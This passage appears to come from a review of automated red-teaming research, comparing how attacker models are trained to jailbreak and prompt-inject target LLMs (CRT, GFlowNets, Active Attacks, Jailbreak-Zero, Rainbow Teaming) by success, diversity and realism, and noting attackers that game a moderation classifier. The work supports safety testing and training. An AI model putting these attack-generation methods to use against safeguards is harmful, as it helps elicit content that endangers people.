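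The scores may understate that advantage. Beutel and colleagues grouped the attacks by step before scoring them, so the scores compare attacks on different goals, and repeating the same attempt ten times doesn't lower an attacker's score. In the printed examples, the single-step attacker's tenth attempt usually repeats its first almost word for word, while the multi-step attackers change theirs. The table hardly measures whether the method produces several different attacks on one goal, which is its main purpose.

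### Breaking safety policies

The other experiment looked for jailbreaks, prompts that make the target break its safety policies. The goals came from requests that people had written to provoke an earlier chatbot, with 5,000 for training and 654 for testing. An attack succeeded if OpenAI's moderation classifier gave the reply a score of at least 0.5 in any category of harm. Because this classifier works for every goal, the researchers could also compare their method with ordinary ("vanilla") reinforcement learning on the classifier's score and with their own version of CRT.

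| Method | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one example | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Vanilla reinforcement learning | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |
| Curiosity (CRT) | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Single-step training | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Multi-step training | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 |
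| Multi-step training, style measure | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |

The untrained attacker's 0.24 is a better baseline for overall diversity than the theoretical maximum, since its attacks closely follow the varied examples. Vanilla training kept less than a tenth of that diversity, and in the printed examples it produces the same question for unrelated goals. Multi-step training kept about 60%, but its success rate was ten points lower than vanilla training's. If a goal counts as achieved when any of the ten attempts works, both methods reach 100%.

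On these averages, each of OpenAI's three attackers beats CRT on both attack success and diversity. Multi-step training scores slightly higher than its style version on success and overall diversity, but the style version scores clearly higher on style diversity, which it was trained to increase.

The result for CRT deserves less trust than the others. A spread of ±0.42 around 0.69 would fit two runs with success rates of about 93% and one of 20%, so the average may not be close to any single run. The printed CRT attacks are strings of words joined by underscores. Hong and colleagues had used a gibberish penalty when attacking targets that follow instructions, but the settings OpenAI lists for its version do not include one.

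The timing of the test also puts CRT at a disadvantage. Hong and colleagues scored every prompt from the run, which gives an attacker credit for moving between themes. OpenAI scored only the finished attackers, which may each have been on a single theme when training stopped. The comparison shows that CRT can leave a tester with a poor attacker at the end of a run, but it provides little evidence about the prompts produced during training.

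### The judge the attacker ignored

In the jailbreak experiment, the researchers wanted attacks that met their specific goal and also broke a general policy. They multiplied success by the other terms, but success itself was an average:

success = 0.5 × goal-specific judge + 0.5 × moderation classifier

The attackers learned to satisfy the classifier, mostly without achieving the goal. An attacker told to elicit one kind of harmful advice would elicit another kind that was easier to get. Single-step training succeeded 15% of the time and multi-step training 3%, according to the goal-specific judge. Vanilla training scored 0% and CRT 1%, but neither had trained on that judge.

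Averaging allows this. Suppose one attack scores 0.9 with the classifier and 0.1 with the goal-specific judge, while another scores 0.45 with both. The averages are 0.50 and 0.45, so the attack that misses its goal ranks higher. The products are 0.09 and 0.20, which reverses the order. The terms that OpenAI did multiply seem to have kept influencing the attacker, whose diversity stayed well above the vanilla level. The paper therefore offers a suggestive contrast, in which the attacker abandoned an aim that was added into its reward but kept pursuing those that were multiplied.

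But the aims also differ in difficulty. The attacker controls its own wording, so it can always make an attack shorter or closer to an example. To satisfy the goal-specific judge, it has to make a well-defended target do one particular thing. The attacker might therefore achieve an easy aim and miss a hard one whichever formula is used.

Averaging also can't explain why the goal-specific success rate fell from 15% to 3%, since single-step and multi-step training used the same average. A more likely cause is that the similarity term applies only to the first attempt. On later attempts, only half of the success score rewards the attacker for pursuing its goal, while the difference term rewards it for differing from its earlier attempts. The printed attacks fit this explanation. By the tenth attempt, the multi-step attackers are asking about power cuts or tax fraud when the goal was to justify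 running someone over.

The prompt-injection experiment offers some evidence that competition between the judges was the problem. In that experiment, the goal-specific judge did not compete with another judge, and the attackers satisfied it 32% to 42% of the time. However, those goals were mostly harmless, which may have made the target easier to attack.

Beutel and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could multiply the two judges' scores, but they don't report trying it. Multiplying might have failed in a different way. If the goal-specific judge scores almost every early attack near zero, the product is near zero too, and the attacker loses the classifier's signal, which an average would preserve.

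Work outside red teaming supports the same conclusion, with the same qualification. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) found that models trained on a sum of rewards often concentrate on whichever aim is much easier, even when the harder one carries more weight. Giving the easier reward only when the harder one passed a threshold worked better. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) is an engineer's account of training a small model to answer questions by searching. In one case, the summed reward was about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, because the model had learned to collect points for good search habits without finding the answer. Verma then multiplied those points by a factor that is zero for a wrong answer and grows with correctness, and the problem stopped. He warns that on a task where nearly every answer is wrong, the same factor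 would remove most of the useful signal. These are one practitioner's runs, but the warning applies directly to red teaming a target that refuses almost everything.

### Unstable runs and scores that mislead

Beutel and colleagues report significant variation between runs and sensitivity to how they shaped the rewards. With three runs per method, many of the smaller differences in their tables are uncertain, including the gap in jailbreak success between single-step and multi-step training. They also removed parts of the reward to see which ones produced the variety, but ran each version only once. The results suggested that similarity to the example contributed much more to jailbreak diversity than the goal-specific judge did, which is plausible given how little the attackers responded to that judge.

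This instability also occurs when rewards are added rather than multiplied. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding a diversity term to the reward improved both diversity and success on unfamiliar goals in some runs, but made others collapse and produce very poor attackers.

The researchers also distrust their diversity scores. They write that CRT's attacks seem highly diverse from the scores but look fairly uniform to a human reader. CRT's diversity score of 0.08 is four times the vanilla score, but its printed attacks repeat nearly the same string for different goals. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) similarly objects that embedding measures need not reflect variety in the style of attack or the type of risk. OpenAI's style measure partly answers this objection, but it also relies on an embedding model, and the highest-scoring attacker was trained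 on that measure.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later OpenAI attacker that is rewarded for successful attacks, with no separate diversity term. An attack that breaks the rules of the exercise earns zero, which amounts to multiplying its reward by zero. Variety comes from training the attacker against many different targets that are themselves learning to resist. In preliminary experiments with a single target, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. In a test with nine fixed targets, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each. Wallace and colleagues judge the variety of attacks on any one target by reading them, so their results cannot be compared with the 2024 tables.

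## Plotting toxicity against diversity: the GFlowNet comparisons

The attackers described so far maximise a reward, so their designers have to add novelty terms, constraints or varied goals to stop them repeating themselves. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is trained to write each prompt with probability proportional to its reward. If one prompt has half the reward of another, the attacker should write it half as often rather than drop it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) brought this method to red teaming in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming and Safety Tuning*.

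The reward combines the judge's score with a preference for natural text. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, write it as

R(x) = π₀(x) · exp(s(x) / β)

where s(x) is the average score of the target's replies to prompt x, π₀ is the starting model and β is a temperature. The best attacker under a KL penalty writes its prompts in these same proportions, so in theory a GFlowNet and ordinary reinforcement learning with that penalty should end in the same place. They differ in how they get there. Ordinary methods learn from prompts the attacker has just written. A GFlowNet reduces the error

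(log π(x) + log Z − log R(x))²

where Z is a learned estimate of the total reward of all possible prompts. The error is defined for any prompt, including one stored much earlier, so the attacker can keep learning from successes that it has stopped writing.

### The temperature as a setting

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two unrelated prompts, which the judge scores at 0.9 and 0.4. Only the first counts as a success. The ideal GFlowNet attacker writes the first exp(0.5/β) times as often as the second.

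| β | Share of the first prompt (success rate) | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 92% | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.01 |

Dividing the score by β is the same as raising exp(score) to the power 1/β, so the term "reward exponent" appears in some papers. A low β, like a weak KL penalty, makes the attacker neglect successful prompts that score slightly below the best.

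Lee, Kim and colleagues trained GFlowNets at values of β from 0.01 to 0.1, and at 1. The attackers were either successful and repetitive or varied and mostly unsuccessful. The researchers therefore added a second stage, maximum likelihood estimation (MLE). They stored every prompt from GFlowNet training, selected those whose judge's score and fluency passed set thresholds, and trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them. This took about two hours, after nearly 42 hours of GFlowNet training. It made the result much less sensitive to β, probably because a prompt that barely passes the filter gets the same weight in training as one with a top score. DiveR-CT's threshold was meant to have a similar effect.

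### From GPT-2 to safety-tuned targets

The main plots show the success rate and mean cosine distance of six methods, with 10,000 prompts per method. Each plot covers one of five target models: GPT-2, Dolly, Gemma-2b-it, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The baselines include few-shot prompting, a supervised attacker trained on 3,003 harmful prompts, plain reinforcement learning (REINFORCE) and CRT, which the paper calls PPO + Novelty.

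Against GPT-2 and Dolly, the plain GFlowNet found prompts that were both successful and diverse. CRT also found successful prompts, but they were less varied. Against the three safety-tuned targets, the plain GFlowNet's success rate dropped sharply. CRT found no successful prompts against Gemma or Llama 2, but achieved a moderate balance of success and diversity against Llama 3.1. Only the GFlowNet with the MLE stage combined high success with high diversity against all five targets. Lee, Kim and colleagues suggest that harmful replies from safety-tuned models are too rare to guide the training. However, they judged replies from GPT-2 and Dolly with a hate-speech classifier and replies from the safety-tuned targets with Llama Guard, so safety training may not explain the whole drop.

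A transfer test gives exact figures for the attackers trained against Gemma. The researchers sent 1,024 prompts from each attacker to Gemma and to ten models that the attackers had not been trained against.

| Method | Success on Gemma | Range over ten other targets |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 18.3% | 7.7% to 27.3% |
| Supervised | 3.9% | 0.2% to 6.3% |
| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0% to 90.8% |
| CRT | 0% | 0% |
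| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 4.5% to 43.6% |
| GFlowNet + MLE | 85.2% | 22.9% to 77.2% |

REINFORCE produced nearly the same prompt every time. That prompt worked on only one of the ten other models, whereas some of the prompts from GFlowNet + MLE worked on every model.

The cosine distances in the main plots cover all of an attacker's prompts, not only the successful ones, so they need more careful interpretation. Against Llama 2, CRT has a distance of 0.85 and a success rate of zero, while GFlowNet + MLE has a distance of 0.68 and a success rate of 62.7%. On these two measures, neither method dominates the other, and CRT belongs on the Pareto frontier even though none of its prompts succeed. Lee, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that random text would be the most diverse. They add a plot that groups prompts by the judge's score, in which GFlowNet + MLE's high-scoring prompts remain diverse and CRT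 has no prompts above 0.2.

Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, applied the two-stage method to newer models, with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 attacker and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 target. The two stages raised the success rate from the supervised starting attacker's 8% to 79% and lowered the mean cosine similarity of its prompts from 0.62 to 0.54, making the prompts more diverse. The researchers still name similarity as a weakness, but they consider the high toxicity enough to offset it.

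### One point per method

The temperature sweep covers only the two GFlowNet versions. Each rival method appears in the main plots as a single point, which shows one balance of toxicity and diversity that the method can reach. If another method's point is higher on both, the setting used for the rival was a poor one, but a different setting might have done better.

CRT's score of zero against Gemma is the clearest reason to read these comparisons cautiously. REINFORCE started from the same supervised attacker and found a prompt that nearly always worked, so effective attacks did exist. CRT's novelty terms probably outweighed a success signal that was almost always zero, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments on safety-tuned Llama models. A lower novelty weight might have given a respectable result.

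Later results support this reading. Yun and colleagues ran their own version of CRT, with only the embedding term for novelty, against four instruction-tuned targets. It succeeded 93% of the time against Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and almost 100% against Mistral-7B-Instruct. Against Gemma-3-4b-it, it averaged 67% with a spread of 47 points over three runs, which is consistent with two runs near 100% and one near zero. The targets and judge were different, so these results do not contradict the earlier zero, but they show that CRT does not always score zero.

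### Distance between categories of harm

Yun and colleagues also objected to the horizontal axis of such plots. They found that prompts could have a high cosine distance and still ask for the same kind of harm, so they proposed a categorical distance. The judge, Llama Guard 2, assigns each prompt to one of 11 hazard categories, such as privacy or hate, and prompts it considers harmless go into a twelfth. Two prompts are at distance 0 if they share a category and 1 if they do not. With pᵢ as the share of prompts in category i, the average over a large set is

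categorical distance = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

An attacker that spreads its prompts evenly over six categories scores 0.83, and one that stays within a single category scores 0 however much its wording varies. Harmless prompts can raise the score, so an attacker scores 0.5 if half its prompts are about privacy and the other half are harmless. The categories are also broad, so fraud, arson and hacking all count as non-violent crime.

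*Active Attacks* is also a training method. Every 1,000 steps, it fine-tunes the target to refuse the successful prompts collected so far, then resets the attacker to its starting state. Old attacks stop earning reward, so the attacker has to find different ones. An attacker trained on the prompts from all the rounds then generates the final test set. The extra fine-tuning adds about 6% to the training time.

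In the paper's plots, CRT and the GFlowNet (with its MLE stage) look fairly diverse by cosine distance but do poorly by categorical distance. The paper's examples for one target, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, are consistent with this. All six CRT prompts are about weaknesses in computer networks, and all six GFlowNet prompts are about finding out where someone lives.

The table shows these examples alongside results from a test that needs no similarity measure. Yun and colleagues trained copies of each target to refuse one method's prompts, then attacked those copies with another method's prompts. The success rates are averages over four targets.

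| Method | Success before any defence | Harm categories in six examples | Its attacks that beat a defence built on Active Attacks | Active Attacks prompts that beat a defence built on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 92% | 1 | 0.0% | 55% |
| CRT | 82% | 1 | 0.7% | 49% |
| GFlowNet | 97% | 1 | 0.2% | 28% |
| GFlowNet + Active Attacks | 89% | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The last two columns are strong evidence of wider coverage. Training on the Active Attacks prompts blocked nearly all the attacks the other methods had found, but training on the other methods' prompts left many of the Active Attacks prompts working. Active Attacks also scored eight points lower on attack success than the GFlowNet, which a plot of categorical distance alone would not show.

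The paper's headline figure is less informative. Against Qwen, 31.28% of Active Attacks prompts beat the GFlowNet defence, while 0.07% of GFlowNet prompts beat the Active Attacks defence, a ratio of more than 400. But 0.07% of 1,024 prompts is less than one prompt per run, so a few more successes would change the ratio greatly. The 31.28% also varied by about 26 points between runs. The test also favours Active Attacks, because its later attackers trained against targets that already refused its earlier prompts.

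### Counting unique attacks

*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026), named after its method, reports attack success alongside the number of distinct successful attacks. Each attacker generates 1,024 prompts, and a prompt succeeds if the judge's average score over five replies exceeds 0.5. A greedy clustering procedure then groups only the successful prompts by embedding similarity, with a threshold of 0.7. Each group counts as one distinct attack, so rewordings of a successful prompt don't raise the count.

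Two of the competing methods work differently from the attackers above. Jailbreak-R1 is an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons before writing an attack, and Rainbow Teaming keeps an archive of attacks sorted by style and topic. The target was again Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

| Method | Success rate | Unique attacks | Mean embedding diversity | Harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 2.5% | 21.0 | 0.72 | 3 |
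| Ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO) | 91.7% | 3.0 | – | – |
| CRT | 36.8% | 4.0 | – | – |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 17.7 | 0.33 | 4 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75.3 | 0.80 | 7 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% (doubtful) | 33.0 | 0.79 | 5 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134.0 | 0.48 | 7 |

The success rate reported for Rainbow Teaming is probably a mistake. Another table in the paper lists 38 successes among the method's 1,024 prompts, or 3.7%, and the text describes its success rate as low.

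Stable-GFlowNet finds the most unique attacks, but Jailbreak-R1 and Rainbow Teaming are well ahead on mean diversity. The number of unique attacks depends heavily on success, because an attacker cannot have more unique attacks than successful prompts. Jailbreak-R1 had about 75 successes, and nearly every one was unique. Stable-GFlowNet had about 948, and roughly one in seven was unique. If Jailbreak-R1's successes stayed distinct, it would match Stable-GFlowNet's 134 unique attacks after about 1,800 prompts. Stable-GFlowNet is the better choice for a tester with a fixed number of queries, while one who can run more queries and wants few duplicates might prefer Jailbreak-R1. Kwon and colleagues caution that the comparison with Jailbreak-R1 is not direct, since they used its published version without retraining it on this target.

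The number of unique attacks also depends on the clustering method. In one set of prompts, the greedy procedure counted 107 for Stable-GFlowNet, 78 for Jailbreak-R1 and 15 for the GFlowNet. HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups, counted 81, 8 and 18. Stable-GFlowNet ranked first under both methods, but Jailbreak-R1 ranked below the GFlowNet under HDBSCAN because its attacks are mostly isolated from one another and form few dense groups.

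Its training removes the estimate of Z, which Kwon and colleagues blame for instability. They compare prompts in pairs and reduce

(log[π(x₁) / π(x₂)] − log[R(x₁) / R(x₂)])²

Z would be the same for both prompts, so it cancels out. They also skip pairs with nearly equal rewards, where noise in the judge's scores could decide which prompt looks better. Finally, they replace the factor π₀(x) in the reward with a fluency filter, which rejects a prompt only if its least likely tokens are too improbable.

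Tests of these changes show how much a baseline's single point on the plot can depend on its settings. With the original factor π₀(x), the GFlowNet found 14 unique attacks. Changing only the fluency rule raised this to 67, the pairwise comparison raised it to 108, and skipping near-ties raised it to 121. About half of the improvement therefore came from a reward change that the older GFlowNet could also use, but the main table shows the older method only with its original rule.

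## Three objectives and adjustable settings: Meta's Jailbreak-Zero

Most of the studies so far report each rival method at one or a few operating points. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, reports 11 settings of a single method, so readers can see what is given up for each gain. It also adds a third objective to success and diversity, which is to make attack prompts read like messages from real users.

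Many tests use a fixed list of harmful requests. Hu and colleagues object that no list covers every risk, and that a developer can train a model to refuse the listed requests without making it safer against other requests. They start instead from policies, which are written descriptions of categories of harm, and use the 14 categories of Meta's Llama Guard, such as defamation, privacy and violent crimes. The attacker receives one description and can try to provoke any reply that breaks that policy.

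### Three scores for a collection of prompts

With P policies and L languages, the scores are

coverage = (1 / PL) · Σ 1[x > N]  
diversity = (1 / PL) · Σ n  
fidelity = (1 / P) · Σ (PPL_D / PPL_p)

The first two sums run over every pair of policy and language, and the third over policies. The experiments below are all in English, so L is 1.

For coverage, x is the number of unique successful prompts the attacker finds for a policy within a fixed budget. A prompt is unique if it shares less than a third of its two-word sequences with any earlier success. The bracket equals 1 when x exceeds N and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the budget at 10,000 generated prompts and N at 1,000, so a policy is covered when more than 10% of the generated prompts are unique successes.

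Coverage is sensitive to this cut-off. An attacker that succeeds 11% of the time on every policy has 100% coverage. One that succeeds 90% of the time on one policy and 9% on the other 13 has only 7% coverage, even though its average success rate is higher, at almost 15%. Coverage also moves in steps of one policy, or about 7 points, so Hu and colleagues report average success beside it. In the July 2026 conference version, they acknowledge that they chose the thresholds by hand, and they do not present them as best for every use.

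For diversity, n is the number of topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts for a policy. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN groups prompts whose embeddings lie close together. Each group counts as one topic, and so does each prompt that belongs to no group. The count depends on the radius within which embeddings are considered close, since a small radius makes nearly every prompt its own topic and a large one merges them all. Like the number of unique attacks in the previous section, the count cannot exceed the number of successful prompts.

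Fidelity uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text:

PPL = exp(−average of log π(next token | earlier tokens))

Here π is a GPT-2 model that the researchers fine-tuned on real users' prompts to ChatGPT. PPL_D is its perplexity on real prompts, and PPL_p is its perplexity on the attacks for policy p. If real prompts have a perplexity of 20 and attacks 40, fidelity is 0.5. DiveR-CT only required fluency to reach a set level, whereas fidelity keeps rising as prompts become more predictable. Very predictable prompts could score above 1, which is the score for real prompts.

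### Settings that need no retraining

The basic attacker is Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter Google model, used without extra training or human-written attack strategies. It writes 20,000 prompts per policy. The target, Llama 3.1 8B, answers each prompt five times, and a prompt succeeds only if Llama Guard 3 judges all five replies unsafe. This rule is strict, since a prompt with an 80% chance of drawing an unsafe reply each time would pass only about a third of the time.

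One setting uses earlier successful attacks to raise diversity. The attacker writes half its prompts as usual. For each of the rest, it is given one of these attacks, chosen at random, and told to pick a different topic.

The other setting, classifier-free guidance, raises fidelity. A small model fine-tuned on real users' prompts helps choose each token, with probabilities

(1 − α) · attacker's probability + α · user model's probability

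At α = 0.1, the user model in effect picks one token in ten.

| Untrained attacker | Policies covered (of 14) | Average success | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 9 | 21.1% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| Guidance, α = 0.1 | 9 | 18.9% | 188.8 | 0.483 |
| Guidance, α = 0.2 | 8 | 12.6% | 175.9 | 0.498 |
| Reference to earlier successes | 8 | 16.3% | 225.3 | 0.474 |
| Reference and guidance, α = 0.1 | 7 | 15.2% | 215.5 | 0.480 |

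Referring to earlier successes added 29 topics, a gain of 15%, but cut average success by almost a quarter. Guidance was a worse trade-off. At α = 0.2, it raised fidelity by only 0.023, cut success by two fifths and reduced the number of topics. The user model isn't trained to attack, so its tokens may spoil prompts that would otherwise have worked.

### Settings in the training data

The other settings change the attacker's training data. Hu and colleagues use direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. In their pairs, the preferred prompt drew five unsafe replies out of five, and the rejected one drew at most three.

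The uniform dataset contains 2,000 randomly chosen pairs for each of the nine policies that the untrained attacker covered. The other five policies supplied no training data, but the trained attacker still covered four of them. Success on the five unseen policies fell when the dataset had more than 3,000 pairs per policy, apparently because the attacker had specialised in the policies it trained on.

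To raise diversity, the researchers start with a larger pool of 3,000 or 5,000 pairs per policy. They repeatedly find the two most similar successful prompts and delete one until 2,000 pairs remain, so the amount of training data stays the same.

To raise fidelity, Jailbreak-Zero adds pairs in which both prompts succeeded but the preferred one has much lower perplexity. The attacker learns little from such a pair except wording.

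| Training data | Policies covered (of 14) | Average success | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 13 | 56.2% | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| Deduplicated from 3,000 | 13 | 54.9% | 216.1 | 0.441 |
| Deduplicated from 5,000 | 12 | 52.5% | 346.4 | 0.436 |
| Uniform, 500 fidelity pairs per policy | 12 | 53.5% | 173.6 | 0.520 |
| Uniform, 1,000 fidelity pairs per policy | 12 | 50.9% | 169.2 | 0.553 |
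| Deduplicated from 5,000, 1,000 fidelity pairs per policy | 12 | 48.4% | 321.0 | 0.506 |

(The paper prints 85.9% for the rows with 12 policies, but 12 of 14 is 85.7%.)

Training on uniform data more than doubled average success, yet the attacker covered fewer topics than before training. A random sample of successes contains mostly the themes the attacker already produces most often, and training on it reinforces them, as happened with DeepMind's attacker and its questions about invisibility. Removing near-duplicates from the 5,000-pair pool raised the number of topics by 90% and lowered success by 3.7 points. Adding 1,000 fidelity pairs to the uniform data raised fidelity by 0.120 and lowered success by 5.3 points. Both trade-offs are much better than those available from the sampling settings.

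The two changes interfere slightly with each other. The fidelity pairs raised the deduplicated attacker's fidelity by only 0.070 and removed 25 topics.

According to its abstract, Jailbreak-Zero allows control over the trade-offs without retraining. This is true of guidance and references to earlier successes, but the tables include results for those only with the untrained attacker. To get a different balance from the trained attacker, a tester has to retrain it on different data or find out whether the sampling settings still work.

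### Moving along a frontier and shifting it

None of the five untrained results dominates any other, so changing the sampling settings only moves the attacker along a frontier, improving one aim at the expense of another. A method shifts the frontier outward when its results dominate the old ones, which is an improvement whatever the tester prefers.

The attacker in the last row of the second table achieves such a shift, beating all five untrained results on coverage, average success, topics and fidelity. No other trained attacker beats even plain generation on every aim, because each loses on topics or fidelity. On success and topics alone, the attacker trained on data deduplicated from 5,000 pairs also dominates all the untrained results, so adding fidelity as a third aim changes which results count as outright improvements. None of the six trained attackers dominates another, so they form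 a new frontier, and changing the pool size or the number of fidelity pairs moves the attacker along it.

The fixed budget covers the prompts an attacker writes during the evaluation, but not those that supplied its training data. For a policy where the untrained attacker succeeds 10% of the time, collecting 5,000 successes for training takes about 50,000 prompts, each with five replies to judge.

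A frontier can also move inward when developers improve the target. Hu and colleagues trained the target in two rounds to refuse prompts that had succeeded. The untrained attacker's average success fell from 21.1% to 13.7% and its topics from 196 to 165. Retraining the other attacker against the new target each time made up for much of the decline, but its success still fell from 48.4% to 39.4% and its topics from 321 to 306.

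### Testing the claim of Pareto optimality

The January 2026 preprint states that fine-tuning achieves "Pareto optimality". Strictly, this would mean that no possible attacker dominates the trained ones, but a table can show only that no tested attacker does. No untrained setting dominated plain generation, for example, but a trained attacker did. Another selection rule or a larger pool might likewise dominate the trained attackers. In the conclusion of the July version, Hu and colleagues write more cautiously that fine-tuning moves the attacker "closer to the Pareto frontier", although the abstract still uses "Pareto optimality".

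The tables also omit rival methods, which Hu and colleagues compare with Jailbreak-Zero only on HarmBench, a fixed list of 200 harmful behaviours, and only by attack success. The untrained version scored 99.5% against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A behaviour counts as achieved if any of 30 prompts works, and the researchers chose those 30 from 1,000 candidates by testing them on smaller models. These scores are therefore not comparable with the per-prompt success rates in the tables above.

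When every attacker used the same number of queries, Jailbreak-Zero still reached 92% success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 37.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 28% for PAIR, two methods that refine their prompts over many rounds. This is good evidence that writing many prompts at once finds successful attacks efficiently. It doesn't show whether CRT, DiveR-CT or a GFlowNet would beat Jailbreak-Zero on topics or fidelity at the same success rate.

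Small differences within the tables also deserve little weight, because the figures have no error estimates. For example, the fidelity scores of 0.433, 0.436 and 0.441 may not differ meaningfully. The trained attackers also learned from the same judge that later scored them. When people reviewed 140 prompts that this judge had counted as successes, they found at least one harmful reply for 118 of them (84%). For the other 22, they found none of the five replies harmful.

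### Matching the balance to the purpose

Hu and colleagues suggest different settings for different uses, putting coverage first for discovering risks, diversity for producing safety-training data, and fidelity for estimating how often a product breaks its policies in live use.

The uniform attacker suits risk discovery because it covers the most policies and has the highest average success. But the 10% cut-off fits this purpose poorly. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming is often used to show that a fault exists, and one real example is enough for that. By Hu and colleagues' rule, an attacker that found 900 different ways to break a policy in 10,000 attempts would not count as covering it. A tester looking for unknown faults would do better with a much lower N and a person to check the examples.

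The case for diversity in safety training is stronger. The deduplicated attacker covers nearly twice as many topics as the uniform one and succeeds only slightly less often. Hu and colleagues did not test whether training a target on the deduplicated attacker's prompts makes it more resistant to new attacks, but Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment in *CHASE*. They trained a model to refuse prompts from an attacker that had developed its own approaches without templates. The model's average score for harmful replies fell by 43.2% across five unfamiliar kinds of attack. An otherwise identical model trained on one fixed family of attacks did not generalise as well.

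Varied prompts are not enough for safety training if they seldom work. Yun and colleagues found that targets trained on prompts from the rarely successful few-shot and supervised attackers in most cases blocked only about half of the attacks in a pool drawn from all their methods. The deduplicated attacker's 52.5% success rate therefore matters as much as its 346 topics.

Using fidelity to estimate real violation rates is the weakest of the three recommendations. A violation rate depends on how often users send each kind of message as well as on how the target replies, but fidelity measures only whether the wording is predictable. Results from an attacker with a fidelity of 1 and a success rate of 50% could not be used to estimate how many of a product's users ask for harmful material. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the general point that test results can't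 support conclusions about deployment without an assumption linking the test prompts to those sent in deployment.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more direct method. Before releasing a model, the company takes recent conversations with an older one, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. The share of bad replies is the estimate of how often the new model will give them after release. Across several releases, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

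The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), compares this with a test set of real user messages. Their wording is perfectly realistic, but the company had selected them because they had made a model misbehave. When a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the selected messages predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, about as often as a coin toss would. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted it in 12. Prompts from a high-fidelity attacker have the same selection bias, because the attacker learned to write them from successful attacks.

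However, OpenAI does not expect replaying conversations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it still relies on adversarial tests for rare but severe failures.

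## Combining success and diversity in one score: attack archives, RedRFT and ToxiPrompt

Readers of Jailbreak-Zero's tables can choose their own balance of success, diversity and realism. Other researchers build the balance into the search or into a single score, which makes methods easy to rank but can hide why one ranks highest.

### A grid in place of a weight

Quality-diversity search, a method from evolutionary computing, looks for a collection of good but different solutions instead of a single best one. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied it to attack prompts. Ten categories of risk, such as criminal planning, and ten styles of attack, such as role play, form a grid of 100 cells. An archive keeps the most effective prompt found so far for each cell.

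Each round of the search has four steps:

1. The algorithm picks a prompt at random from the archive and chooses a different cell to aim for, favouring cells where the current prompt works poorly.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new risk category and then to fit the new style.
3. A filter discards the result if its wording is too close to the original prompt.
4. The target replies to the new prompt, and a judge compares this reply with the one drawn by the cell's current prompt. The prompt that drew the less safe reply stays in the archive.

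After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the archived prompts successful against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search did worse when it wrote each prompt from scratch or rewrote prompts only within their own cell, which suggests that an attack that works for one kind of risk can be adapted to another.

This search needs no weight on diversity because each prompt competes only with others in its cell. A mediocre prompt stays until a better one is found for that cell, even if prompts in other cells are far more effective. But the grid determines how much variety the search keeps. With one large cell, the archive would hold only the most effective prompt. If each style were split into ten, it would hold up to 1,000 prompts, many of them probably weaker. The grid also determines which prompts count as different. Only one prompt per cell can stay,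 even if the others are very different from it, while near-copies in different cells can all stay.

The researchers added the filter because near-copies were a problem. It lowered the archive's success rate from 99% to 92% and its self-BLEU from 0.79 to 0.42. The filter's threshold therefore trades success for diversity, much as a weight on diversity would.

An archive's success rate is also defined differently from the rates in earlier sections. Samvelyan and colleagues divide the number of successful prompts in the archive by the total number it holds, and *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) uses the same definition. Failed attempts no longer count once a better prompt has replaced them, so the rate measures how good the surviving prompts are, not how often the search succeeds.

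A safety-training experiment suggests that an archive can fill every cell of its grid and still miss many effective attacks within those cells. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to refuse the prompts from 12 archives, then tested it on prompts from three others. Attack success on those prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran a new search against the trained model, using the same 100 cells, success reached 39%.

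### The quality-diversity score

Two numbers usually summarise an archive:

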